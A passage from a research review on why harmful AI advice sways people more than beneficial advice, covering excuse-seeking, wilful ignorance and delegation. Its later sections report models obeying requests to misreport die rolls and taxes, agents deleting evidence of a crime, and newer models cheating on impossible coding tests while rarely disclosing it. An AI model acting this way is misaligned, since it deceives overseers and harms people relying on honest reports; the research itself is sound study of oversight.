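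*AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) tested both advice to cooperate and advice to defect. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. Before choosing, 400 of the 500 participants could chat with a version of ChatGPT that promoted either cooperation or defection. The other 100 had no chatbot.

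Among players who did not know the chatbot was biased, Aharon and colleagues report an effect on choices only when the chatbot promoted defection. The chatbot that promoted cooperation made players more confident that the other person would cooperate, but did not detectably make them cooperate more. That confidence is also a reason to defect in this game, since defecting against a cooperator gives the highest payoff.

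This looks much like the asymmetry in the die-roll experiments, but limited room for choices to move is a less likely explanation here. In earlier research with the same payments, 50.6% of players cooperated, so advice had almost equal room to shift choices in either direction. The difference between the two effects still needs its own test, though. With about 100 people per group, bad advice would have had to move choices by roughly 24 percentage points more than good advice for the difference to be statistically significant.

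Some players knew what both their own chatbot and the other player's were promoting. Aharon and colleagues had expected this knowledge to cancel the chatbots' influence, but the chatbots still changed these players' choices, and the researchers conclude that choices followed the chatbot's bias in both directions. When both players know that they are both being encouraged to cooperate, the advice may give them a reason to trust each other, which private advice would not.

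### Asking people to give their own money

The best evidence that people sometimes follow beneficial suggestions at their own expense comes from fundraising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave more than those who talked to a canvasser, by 14.7% of the bonus (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 18.1%). Unless the canvassers made people give less than they would have on their own, the AI raised giving by at least about that much.

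The chatbot in Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment did not raise donations, but nobody had told it to argue for giving, and participants' decisions involved £97 rather than £1.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared short donation appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by human writers. In two experiments with 1,300 people in total, the AI appeals raised slightly more money. Each person saw six appeals for six charities and divided a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. A better appeal could therefore take money from another charity rather than from the reader, and since everyone saw appeals, there was no baseline for giving without them. Caffier and colleagues also cite a preprint by White and others with a better comparison, in which people who had a personalised conversation with a chatbot gave more to charity than people whose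 conversation was about an unrelated topic.

None of these experiments measures the asymmetry, because nobody in them argued for keeping the money. Together, though, they rule out the strongest version of the claim, that people ignore a suggestion to do good when it costs them something. It may matter that donation appeals name someone who benefits, whereas following the honest advice in the die-roll task helps nobody in particular.

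### Good and bad examples among people

*Contagion of Pro- and Anti-Social Behavior Among Peers and the Role of Social Proximity* (Dimant, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which antisocial behaviour spread more readily between peers than prosocial behaviour. *The Impact of Downward Social Information on Contribution Decisions* (Croson and Shang, 2008) found that donors to a public radio station tended to increase their gift when they heard that someone else had given more than they had the year before, and to reduce it when they heard that someone had given less.

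Both results show that bad examples can spread, and the radio donors show that good ones can too. But copying a selfish example, such as a stingy donation, also saves money, so this research cannot separate bad behaviour from profitable behaviour either. It also concerns what other people do rather than what an adviser recommends.

### Self-interest or wrongdoing

The table sorts the main experiments by what the advice promoted and who gained from it. It includes the die-roll experiments for comparison.

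| Experiment | What the advice promoted | Who gains by following it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-roll experiments | Lying or honesty | The liar; honesty pays less | Only advice to lie had a detectable effect |
| Aharon and colleagues | Defection or cooperation | The defector; cooperation helps the other player | Without knowledge of the bias, a reported effect on choices only for defection |
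| Babin and Chauhan | Whatever the adviser thought best | Depends on the game | More prosocial behaviour in all three games |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Giving to charity | The charity, at the giver's expense | AI raised more than professional canvassers |
| Greubel and colleagues | The better or the worse fund | The investor, if it is the better fund | Large effects in both directions |
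| Lyu and colleagues | Rule-based or outcome-based judgement | Nobody | Similar effects in both directions |
| Venerina and colleagues | Answers against accepted norms | Nobody | An effect when the AI gave reasons; no test of the opposite direction |

Self-interest explains most of this pattern. Bad advice has more influence than good advice when the bad choice benefits the person making it, but not when people want the right answer or have nothing to gain. The investors who followed bad advice lost money, but their choices also fit this explanation because they believed they were choosing the better fund.

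The donations fit this explanation less well, because people gave money away after a conversation. A weaker version can account for them if personal gain makes a suggestion easier to accept, but a good enough argument can still persuade people to give something up. If so, the gap in influence between harmful and beneficial advice should be largest when the beneficial advice only repeats what people already know, as the honest advice in the die-roll task mostly did.

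These experiments don't show that people find a suggestion more persuasive because it is immoral. They don't refute the idea either, because none of them separates wrongdoing from personal gain. Choosing a worse fund, for example, isn't immoral. The missing experiment would use AI advice to encourage people to break a rule for someone else's benefit while their own pay stays the same, as with the backdated form. If self-interest drives the asymmetry, that advice should be no more persuasive than advice to keep the rule.

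Researchers still need to compare selfish and generous AI advice in a large experiment that includes a group given no advice. The punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues offers a suitable choice: people could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. But each of its five groups had only about 12 decision-makers. If about half of people chose the generous option without advice, researchers would need roughly 520 people in each of three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points between the effects of selfish and generous advice.

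The most informative experiment on overseers would vary both the AI's recommendation and how much reviewers gain by working quickly. Some claims reviewers would earn more for closing cases quickly, while others would have a fixed salary and protected time to read each file. Within each group, the system would randomly recommend reading the file, recommend skipping it, or make no recommendation. If self-interest explains why harmful advice has more influence than beneficial advice, the difference should be smaller among reviewers with protected time. If the difference were just as large in that group, something other than the reviewer's own gain would have to explain it.

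## Excuse-seeking: using advice to justify a wanted choice

Self-interest explains why people follow profitable advice, but not why they need it. In the die-roll experiments, the dishonest texts made more people lie, even though they changed neither the payment for a 6 nor the chance of getting caught. Someone who cared only about money would have claimed a 6 without reading anything.

One possible explanation is that the extra liars already wanted the money, and the advice gave them an excuse to take it. Most of the evidence comes from students and online participants who divided small sums, although in one experiment people acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions.

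### How a reason becomes an excuse

The claims reviewer wants to save the hour it would take to read the medical file. She also wants to think of herself as fair, which is hard if she refuses a sick man's claim without reading his file. While these wishes conflict, she may well read it. Then she sees the system's comment that refusals of this type nearly always stand. "Nearly always" could mean 99% or 80%, and neither figure would tell her much about this man, but she doesn't ask. The comment lets her skip the file and still think of herself as fair, so she gives it more weight than it deserves. If the system had offered an equally vague reason for reading the file, she might have noticed how vague it was.

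*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the economic research behind this account. It treats self-image as a set of beliefs about one's own traits and values. People know these imperfectly and partly infer them from their own actions. A selfish act is therefore unwelcome evidence about oneself, even if nobody else learns of it, and an excuse weakens that evidence. The paper adds that some self-deception must be involved, because many excuses are easy to see through.

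This account makes two predictions that self-interest alone does not. The first is that people will behave less selfishly when they no longer have an excuse, even if they would gain as much from selfishness as before. The second is that a poor reason will stop influencing people when they have nothing to gain from accepting it.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested the first prediction with a dictator game, which Bénabou and Henkel describe in detail. The dictator received $6 under option A and $5 under option B. In the version with a conflict of interest, the other player received $1 under A and $5 under B, so the dictator could give up $1 to give the other player $4 more. When dictators saw all these payments, 74% chose B.

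Another group saw only their own payments. They knew the other player's payments were equally likely to be the ones above or swapped between A and B. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. Participants could click a button to find out for free. Anyone willing to give up a dollar so that a stranger gains four should click, but only 56% did. Of those who didn't, 87% chose A. Dana and colleagues described such uncertainty as moral "wiggle room", and researchers call choosing not to look wilful ignorance.

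The original experiment had only 32 dictators in the group that could click and 19 in the comparison group, but the result has held up. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind version, where the experimenters also could not link choices to people. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

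Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, who also led the experiments on dishonest advice, summarise the meta-analysis in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*. They report that 55% of choices were altruistic when people had full information and 39% when they could avoid it. But their separate percentages of selfish choices for people who looked and people who didn't imply that about 54% of choices were altruistic when people could avoid the information, so the pooled drop of 15.6 points is the safer figure.

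How many people avoid information depends heavily on the set-up. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, across 14 of the studies in the meta-analysis. It also lists settings where researchers found no effect, including Norwegian samples and some donation experiments. Bribery may be another exception. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* suggests this is because people have less need of an excuse where taking the largest bribe is not seen as a serious violation.

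### Lies that are almost true

The die-roll task itself provides an excuse for lying. In an experiment by Shalvi and colleagues (2011), some people rolled once and others rolled three times, but only the first roll counted. People who saw extra rolls lied more, and the distribution of their reports looked much like that of the highest of three rolls. The highest of three fair rolls is a 6 about 42% of the time and averages about 4.96, compared with 16.7% and 3.5 for a single roll.

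The later rolls contained no information about the first one. They only gave people a number they had really seen, which apparently felt less dishonest to report than an invented one. In another test, people judged a lie less unethical when the reported number had come up on one of the extra rolls. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also encouraged their students in Zurich to roll again, so some of the extra high numbers there may have come from students who reported a later roll instead of the first.

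A reviewer could use an AI-generated case summary in the same way. If she reads three lines about the medical evidence and then records that she has "reviewed the medical evidence", her statement is false under the company's procedure, but it resembles something she did.

### Risk and arithmetic as excuses

People can also use uncertainty about whether a gift will do any good as an excuse not to give. In an experiment by Exley (2016), participants chose between a certain payment and a lottery that might pay nothing. They were equally averse to risk when both options paid themselves and when both paid a charity. But they became more averse to the charity's risk when the alternative was certain money for themselves, and more tolerant of their own risk when the alternative was certain money for the charity.

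In both cases, people's attitudes to risk shifted in the direction that justified keeping the money. General caution cannot explain both changes, since a cautious person would avoid the lottery whoever stood to win it. Bénabou and Henkel also report that the pattern was stronger among people who avoided information in the game by Dana and colleagues, which suggests that some people use several kinds of excuse.

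People can use even simple addition as an excuse for a selfish choice. Exley and Kessler (2019), in *Motivated Errors*, asked 198 online participants to choose repeatedly between money for themselves and a donation to a children's charity. They displayed the donation as a list of amounts, such as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents. In some choices they added a zero to the list, which left the total unchanged, but participants chose the donation 6 percentage points less often, down from 58%. Adding another positive amount, which raised the donation by a third on average, made them choose it only about 10 points more often.

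When the researchers gave other participants the same lists but made both options donations to charity, the extra zero no longer mattered. Inability to add did not explain the original effect either, since people who had to calculate the totals got 98% of them right. The effect persisted after practice and, in a weaker form, when the screen displayed the total. It disappeared only when participants had to type in the correct total before choosing. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister, in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every published result from the original data, but criticised the documentation of the code.

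These experiments support both predictions, since excuses increased selfish choices and bad reasons mattered mainly when people could gain from them. None of the experiments involved advice, but they show that people use excuses they come across, and a recommendation from an AI system could be one.

### A simple model of moral cost

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates what excuses can and can't explain. Suppose each person would feel some discomfort after cheating, and cheats when the gain exceeds that discomfort. If discomfort is spread evenly across people from 0 to 10 and the gain is 2.5, then the 25% of people whose discomfort is below 2.5 will cheat.

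Now let advice multiply everyone's moral cost by m. A person cheats if m × cost is less than 2.5, so

Share who cheat = 2.5 / (10 × m)

Dishonest advice that cuts the cost by 30% (m = 0.7) raises the share to about 36%, while honest advice that raises the cost by 30% (m = 1.3) lowers the share to about 19%.

| Advice | m | Share who cheat | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25.0% | |
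| Dishonest | 0.7 | 35.7% | +10.7 |
| Honest, at full weight | 1.3 | 19.2% | −5.8 |
| Honest, at a fifth of its weight | 1.06 | 23.6% | −1.4 |

The model does produce an asymmetry in percentage points. If advice changes moral costs by a proportion k in either direction, the effect of advice promoting dishonesty is (1 + k) / (1 − k) times that of advice promoting honesty, or about 1.9 times when k is 0.3. But this result depends on the assumption that advice changes costs proportionally. If advice instead changed everyone's cost by one unit, 35% would cheat after a decrease and 15% after an increase, and the two effects would be equal in size.

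Honest advice also works in this model. It dissuades 23% of the people who would otherwise have cheated, while dishonest advice wins over only 14% of those who would have been honest. For honest advice to become useless, easier excuses are not enough, and people must also discount advice they don't want to hear. In the last row of the table, they give honest advice a fifth of its proper weight, and its effect almost disappears.

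The results of Leib and colleagues do not show whether people discounted the honest advice. By a rough estimate from the reported sixes, dishonest advice raised the share of people telling the most profitable lie from 5% to 19%. In the model, it would have to cut moral costs by about 74% to do this. If people did not discount honest advice, and it raised moral costs by the same 74%, the share would fall only from 5% to about 2.9%, a change too small for their experiment to detect.

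### Do people discount unwelcome advice?

The clearest evidence of selective discounting comes from an experiment by Möbius and colleagues on beliefs about intelligence rather than honesty. Participants took an IQ test and then received signals about whether they had scored in the top half. Each signal was right 75% of the time, so someone who initially saw a 50% chance of being in the top half should move to 75% after a good signal and 25% after a bad one. Participants adjusted their beliefs roughly as they should after good news but too little after bad news. This difference disappeared when the signals were about a robot's score instead of their own.

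The greater influence of good news may also vanish when people expect to learn the truth. Coutts (2019) told participants that they would learn their results at the end of the experiment, and good news influenced them no more than bad news did. Drobner (2022) compared people who expected to find out with people who did not, and found that the second group reacted more one-sidedly. If this carries over to oversight, a claims reviewer who never hears what happened after her refusals should find it easier to ignore warnings than one who sees the appeals.

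Bénabou and Henkel also describe experiments in which people had a moral reason to dislike the news:

- Heese and Chen (2025) let people collect information about whether a profitable choice would hurt someone else. People stopped searching sooner when the evidence so far suggested that it would not.
- Exley (2020) found that people gave much more weight to a charity's performance ratings when they could keep the money themselves than when they were choosing between two charities.
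- Gneezy and colleagues (2020) had participants act as financial advisers and offered them a commission on one investment, which was worse for the client. Advisers who learned about the commission before they compared the investments recommended that one more often than advisers who learned about it afterwards, provided that the risks left some room for argument.

Other evidence is less favourable to the idea of excuse-seeking. Di Tella and colleagues (2015) found that people who had more to gain by being selfish were more likely to believe that the other player had been selfish too, which would have given them an excuse. Follow-up studies have generally failed to find such distorted beliefs.

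On balance, people often give unwelcome information too little weight, especially if it is ambiguous and nobody will correct them later. That they treat honest advice this way is still an inference. The honest texts in the die-roll experiment were generally worse argued than the dishonest ones, so readers may have ignored them for good reason. Researchers could test this by asking people how convincing a text is and varying whether the reader or a stranger would earn the money from a lie. If people discount honest advice because it is unwelcome, they should find the same honest text less convincing when the money would be theirs.

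### Profiting from an algorithm

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 788 online participants could have an algorithm misreport die rolls for them. They earned a penny for every point it reported over ten rolls. They set the algorithm on a seven-step slider, from fully accurate reports (35 points) to ten reported sixes (60 points). In the neutral version, the ends of the slider were labeled "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

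If participants cheated because they could avoid knowing exactly what the algorithm would do, showing them what it would do should have reduced cheating. Half of them therefore saw a table of the reports that each setting would produce. They used it, trying 7.5 settings on average compared with 2.8 among people without the table, and they predicted the algorithm's reports more accurately. But they cheated about as much, with an average setting of 4.28 compared with 4.09 without the table, a difference that chance could easily explain.

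Labeling the ends of the slider "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31% to 20%, while the share choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%. So people could cheat even when they understood the mechanics, but an innocent name for what they were doing seems to have helped. Another possible explanation is that participants simply inferred from the word "cheating" which answer the researchers disapproved of.

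Engelmann and colleagues also asked participants to predict the algorithm's reports and paid a bonus for the most accurate predictions. The more dishonest the setting people had chosen, the more they underestimated what it would earn them. Part of this apparent self-deception is arithmetic, because someone who chose the top setting would receive the maximum of 60 points and could only err by predicting too little.

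A system that recommends "streamlining" a refusal gives the claims reviewer a similarly comfortable way to describe her choice. On this evidence, a button labelled "refuse without reading the medical file" might change her decision more than a more detailed explanation of how the recommendation works.

### Leaving the explanation unopened

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to oversight. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, using an AI system's predictions of who would fail to repay. They could also ask for an explanation of a prediction. Some explanations revealed that the system had marked down borrowers for being non-White or female, and participants who learned this were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. The explanations were therefore useful for oversight if people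 read them.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. This gap alone proves little, because a risk score is quick to read and obviously useful, while an explanation takes more effort.

The better evidence comes from how Chan varied participants' pay. Some earned a bonus if the loans were repaid, so they shared the lender's interest in profit. The others' pay did not depend on repayment. Participants offered the bonus were more likely to look at the predictions but less likely to look at the explanations, particularly if they knew that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than the others did.

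Someone who wants the loans repaid should, if anything, want to know more about the prediction. Chan also replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, and the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. So participants with a bonus were avoiding the explanations that could have forced them to choose between their bonus and treating a borrower fairly, rather than explanations in general.

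These participants had to decide whether to accept an AI system's recommendation, and they gained from accepting it. An insurer that pays its reviewers per closed case and puts explanations behind a "show more" link would create much the same situation. However, the participants were not working loan officers, and avoiding an explanation is different from following bad advice.

### Motive or inattention

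People may also leave information unopened because they are distracted, confused or in a hurry. Researchers usually try to rule this out by comparing how many people avoid information with how many act selfishly when they have it. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, point out that this comparison fails because a generous person might carelessly miss the button that reveals the information and then take the larger payment.

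They therefore added a control condition to the game by Dana and colleagues. Everything stayed the same except that the dictator's payment went to another participant. The dictator had nothing to gain from either option, so she had no selfish choice to excuse. If people avoided information only to protect their self-image, everyone in this condition should have clicked to see it.

Across four studies with 4,626 participants, many still avoided the information. Exley and Kessler conclude that concern for self-image accounts for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game. The rest could come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a wish to avoid choosing between two people. The published version, *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), has 6,421 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

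Vu and Leib reply that carelessness cannot be the full explanation. In their meta-analysis, people who chose to see the information were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice than people who received it automatically. If people missed the button at random, those who clicked it should have been no more generous than anyone else. But careful people may also tend to be generous, which would produce the same gap without anyone looking for an excuse.

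Paying people to look tests more directly whether laziness explains why they avoid information. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) gave participants a sealed envelope that contained either a $10 donation or nothing. Participants could donate the contents or take about $2.50 for themselves. Slightly fewer than half left the envelope closed when opening it was free. When leaving it closed meant losing 10 cents, about 30% still did. Laziness could explain their choice only if they valued avoiding the effort at more than 10 cents, which is possible but less plausible than laziness when looking is free.

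Inattention and excuse-seeking can also work together. In the experiment with the extra zero, people added less carefully when carelessness justified keeping the money than when both options went to charity. Similarly, a reviewer may overlook lines in a file unintentionally, but do so more often when reading them would take her an hour.

For an insurer, a log full of unopened explanations is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since most of the people who left them unopened may just not have bothered. In Chan's experiment, 55% of participants overall skipped the explanations, but only about 10 percentage points of that depended on pay. That effect still matters for oversight despite its size, because it appeared when the explanation might have shown that the system had treated someone unfairly.

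## Permission-giving: how a suggestion changes norms and shares blame

Before any recommendation appears, the claims reviewer already wants to save an hour by skipping the medical file, which is the wish that excuse-seeking describes. Permission-giving is the recommendation's added effect. It can make skipping the file seem allowed or common, and it can let her share the blame if the refusal proves wrong.

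Most of the evidence comes from online participants who judged other people's choices, gave instructions to a machine, or imagined working under an AI supervisor. None of them reviewed AI outputs as their job.

### What a machine can permit

In the die-roll experiment, Leib and colleagues found that dishonest advice made lying seem more appropriate and more common, even though the advisers had no authority. An AI system also has no authority to waive a company's procedure, but its recommendations may carry some at work. A reviewer's employer bought the software and told her to use it, so she may take its recommendation as the company's current view, even if the manual says otherwise. This is a guess about offices, since the advice in the experiment came from strangers and a language model.

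An AI system may be better placed than a human adviser to show that an act is common. GPT-J had no data on what other participants did, but a claims system with a log of ten thousand decisions could accurately report that most reviewers skip the file. Because the same system advises all the reviewers, it could also make skipping common by persuading enough of them to do it.

Both signals give bad suggestions more influence than good ones, because a recommendation to read the file only repeats a procedure the reviewer already knows. But ignoring a good recommendation can still make her more culpable, even if it tells her nothing new.

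### Paying to punish a selfish choice

The punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues tested whether advice protects the person who follows it from punishment. Fifty-one people and GPT-4 wrote advice to keep all 100 points and advice to give 40 of them to charity. Sixty other people then made the choice, with or without advice. That was too few to show whether advice changed behaviour, but their choices meant that the later punishments would affect real people.

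The main participants were 633 evaluators, a representative sample of the US population. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Punishment cost the evaluators money, since 100 points were worth £4. They knew what the decision-maker had chosen, which option the advice had recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they did not read the advice itself. Every evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and choice.

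| Advice received | Points spent on punishing a selfish choice | Points spent on punishing a prosocial choice | Extra points a selfish person lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 | 10 |
| Selfish | 4.34 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Prosocial | 6.12 | 1.7 | 13 |

The last column is three times the difference between the two before it. Selfishness earned 40 points more than generosity, so on average it was still more profitable in every row. But selfish advice cut the penalty other people imposed for selfishness by about 40%, so bad advice does shield the person who follows it from some punishment. Prosocial advice raised the penalty by about a quarter, because a person who acts selfishly after it has rejected an explicit alternative.

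AI advice protected people from punishment about as much as human advice did. Evaluators spent an average of 4.33 points on punishing people who had followed selfish advice from an AI and 4.35 on those who had followed it from a human. The 95% confidence interval for this difference extends only about a third of a point either way, so the experiment would probably have detected any difference large enough to matter in practice. After prosocial advice, the averages were 6.03 for AI and 6.21 for human advice, again with no significant difference.

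Evaluators did assign slightly less responsibility to AI advisers than to human advisers. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), ratings averaged 37.8 for selfish choices that followed human advice and 35.7 for those that followed AI advice. In both cases, evaluators assigned more than 60% of the responsibility to the decision-maker. They had to divide responsibility between two parties but could punish only one of them, which may be why the small difference in responsibility did not lead to a difference in punishment.

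Evaluators' general preference for people who take advice explains only part of the result. They punished even generous people a little more for ignoring a selfish recommendation, but following advice reduced punishment by 1.78 points for selfish choices and only 0.50 for generous ones.

These judgements do little to explain why bad advice would influence people more than good advice. Selfish advice lowered the punishment of selfish choices by 1.07 points, and prosocial advice raised it by 0.71. The 0.36-point difference has a standard error of roughly 0.26, so it could easily be due to chance. If people anticipated such judgements, good advice should discourage selfish choices about as much as bad advice encourages them.

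Social cover explains the die-roll results even less well, because participants faced no punishment. They also did not assign significantly more responsibility to the adviser after dishonest advice than after honest advice.

A claims reviewer has more reason to want an AI suggestion to reduce her blame, since her name is on the refusal. However, the people whom the evaluators judged in the experiment had no duty to check the advice they received, while the reviewer's employer pays her to notice when the system is wrong. That makes her closer to the lawyers Leib and colleagues mention, whom courts fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. To measure how much a suggestion would reduce her blame, the experiment would need a version in which the decision-maker's job was to check the advice.

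### Blame when the machine does the work

A person can also share blame by handing over the task itself. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 participants at a German university solved picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made errors at the same rate as the people in the room.

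Participants then decided how much to add to or take from the payment of the person who had made this decision for them. After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received €0.44 more on average than people who had relied on their own work, a significant difference. People who had delegated to a human received only €0.10 more, which was not significant.

Feier and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that machines may help people to avoid punishment where human delegates do not. The published averages and p-values imply that the advantages of delegating to a machine and to a person differ by about €0.35, with a standard error of about €0.27. The failures were also honest mistakes in a puzzle, so the experiment tests leniency towards bad luck or poor judgement more than towards selfishness.

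Participants did not seem to exploit the leniency. When they could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% when they could delegate to a person, a difference that chance could explain. A reduction in blame can influence a decision only if the person making it expects that reduction, and neither this experiment nor the one on advice shows that people do.

### Setting a goal without asking how

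Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, examined a form of permission that people give to machines. Their participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and ten reported sixes 60. The researchers could check every report against the rolls shown, which tends to make people more honest than a private roll does.

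In the first experiment, 597 people reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". Others chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of example reports to train the machine. The last group set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine groups report for themselves if they preferred, and about half did.

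Both experiments had very similar results. About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, about 75% when they wrote rules and about half when they chose training examples. Among those who set only a goal, 12 to 16% were honest, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

The fall in honesty from 95% to 12–16% probably overstates how many people the dial led to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Still, the dial did increase cheating. Random turning would have put only 14% of people at maximum profit, and at least twice that share chose it. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories.

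Their explanation is that a vague instruction makes cheating feel less immoral. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that it is a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a wish to earn more, which is respectable in itself. The algorithm then changed randomly chosen rolls until the total reached the target, so the participant never had to decide which number to falsify. This resembles wilful ignorance, except that what the participant doesn't know is the method.

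Scientific American likewise reports earlier evidence that delegating a task can make people feel less guilty about unethical results. But when Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility, they found no clear pattern in the answers. They also had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, since those people had to spell out the lie. Perhaps writing one false rule in advance is easier than typing false numbers while looking at the true ones.

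The slider experiment by Engelmann and colleagues suggests that an innocent-sounding instruction matters more than ignorance of the outcome. This is relevant to overseers because they give instructions as well as receive suggestions. If the claims reviewer tells her system to "clear the backlog by Friday", she leaves it to find that closing files unread is quickest. If she had to write "refuse these 40 claims without opening the medical files", she would probably hesitate. The same applies when the system proposes the goal and she only approves it.

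### Who carries out a request to cheat

Köbis and colleagues next had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than the human. In a later experiment on tax, writers wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but significant difference.

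Human and machine agents differed much more in what they did with the requests. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. The tax experiment also had an identifiable victim, since the 35% tax went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives these rates of obedience to requests for full cheating:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
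|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Human and machine agents both followed honest instructions in more than 96% of cases. The gap on dishonest requests remained when the researchers swapped the two groups' instructions, so differences in wording did not cause it. In another test, on die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

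A dishonest person who asks a colleague for help therefore risks a refusal, but these models mostly complied. When a machine replaces the colleague, the person who might object is whoever reviews the machine's work.

The researchers also tried three warnings to the machine: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a specific one adding that inaccurate reporting is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting under any circumstances. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which the operator writes and the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's request.

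In both tasks, placing the prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best. Any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die-roll task, but the three newer models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. In the tax task, the milder warnings also produced mostly honest reports when they followed the user's request, except from Llama. But a user who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition, so an operator would have to attach it automatically and write a new one for each foreseeable kind of misconduct.

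### How newer models behave

All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models, many of them newer, on a much worse request. Each model acted as an agent monitoring messages at a fictional trading firm, under instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed that an employee had discovered fraud, gone to meet the executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The executive then asked the agent to delete the employee's messages.

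The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large, did so in all ten of their runs. GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in every run. Because each model had only ten runs of a single scenario, one that never deleted evidence could still do so in up to a quarter of cases.

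Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to hide a violent crime but obeyed nearly every request to misreport a die roll. Refusing a shocking order is therefore poor evidence that a model would refuse a petty one, and an insurer's reviewers will see petty ones far more often.

Some models from 2026 also cheat without being asked to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. When these three models cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time. An overseer who gives such a model a goal may therefore get a dishonest result without asking for one or finding out.

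Rules in the instructions help, but their wording matters. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), most models complied fully with a rule stating what the law "requires" when nothing else conflicted with it. Adding information about the penalty made every model tested comply less. One possible reason is that a stated fine makes breaking the rule look like something that can be paid for rather than something forbidden.

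None of these tests repeats the die-roll or tax requests, so they don't show how often current models would obey them. They do show that newer models differ too much for a single rate to describe them all. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) offers a design for a closer comparison. It pairs prompts that order an agent to secure a result with prompts that only give it a target, which separates obedience from cheating on the agent's own initiative.

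### Orders from an AI supervisor

Machines seem to grant permission less effectively than people do. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in an experiment with real incentives, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI.

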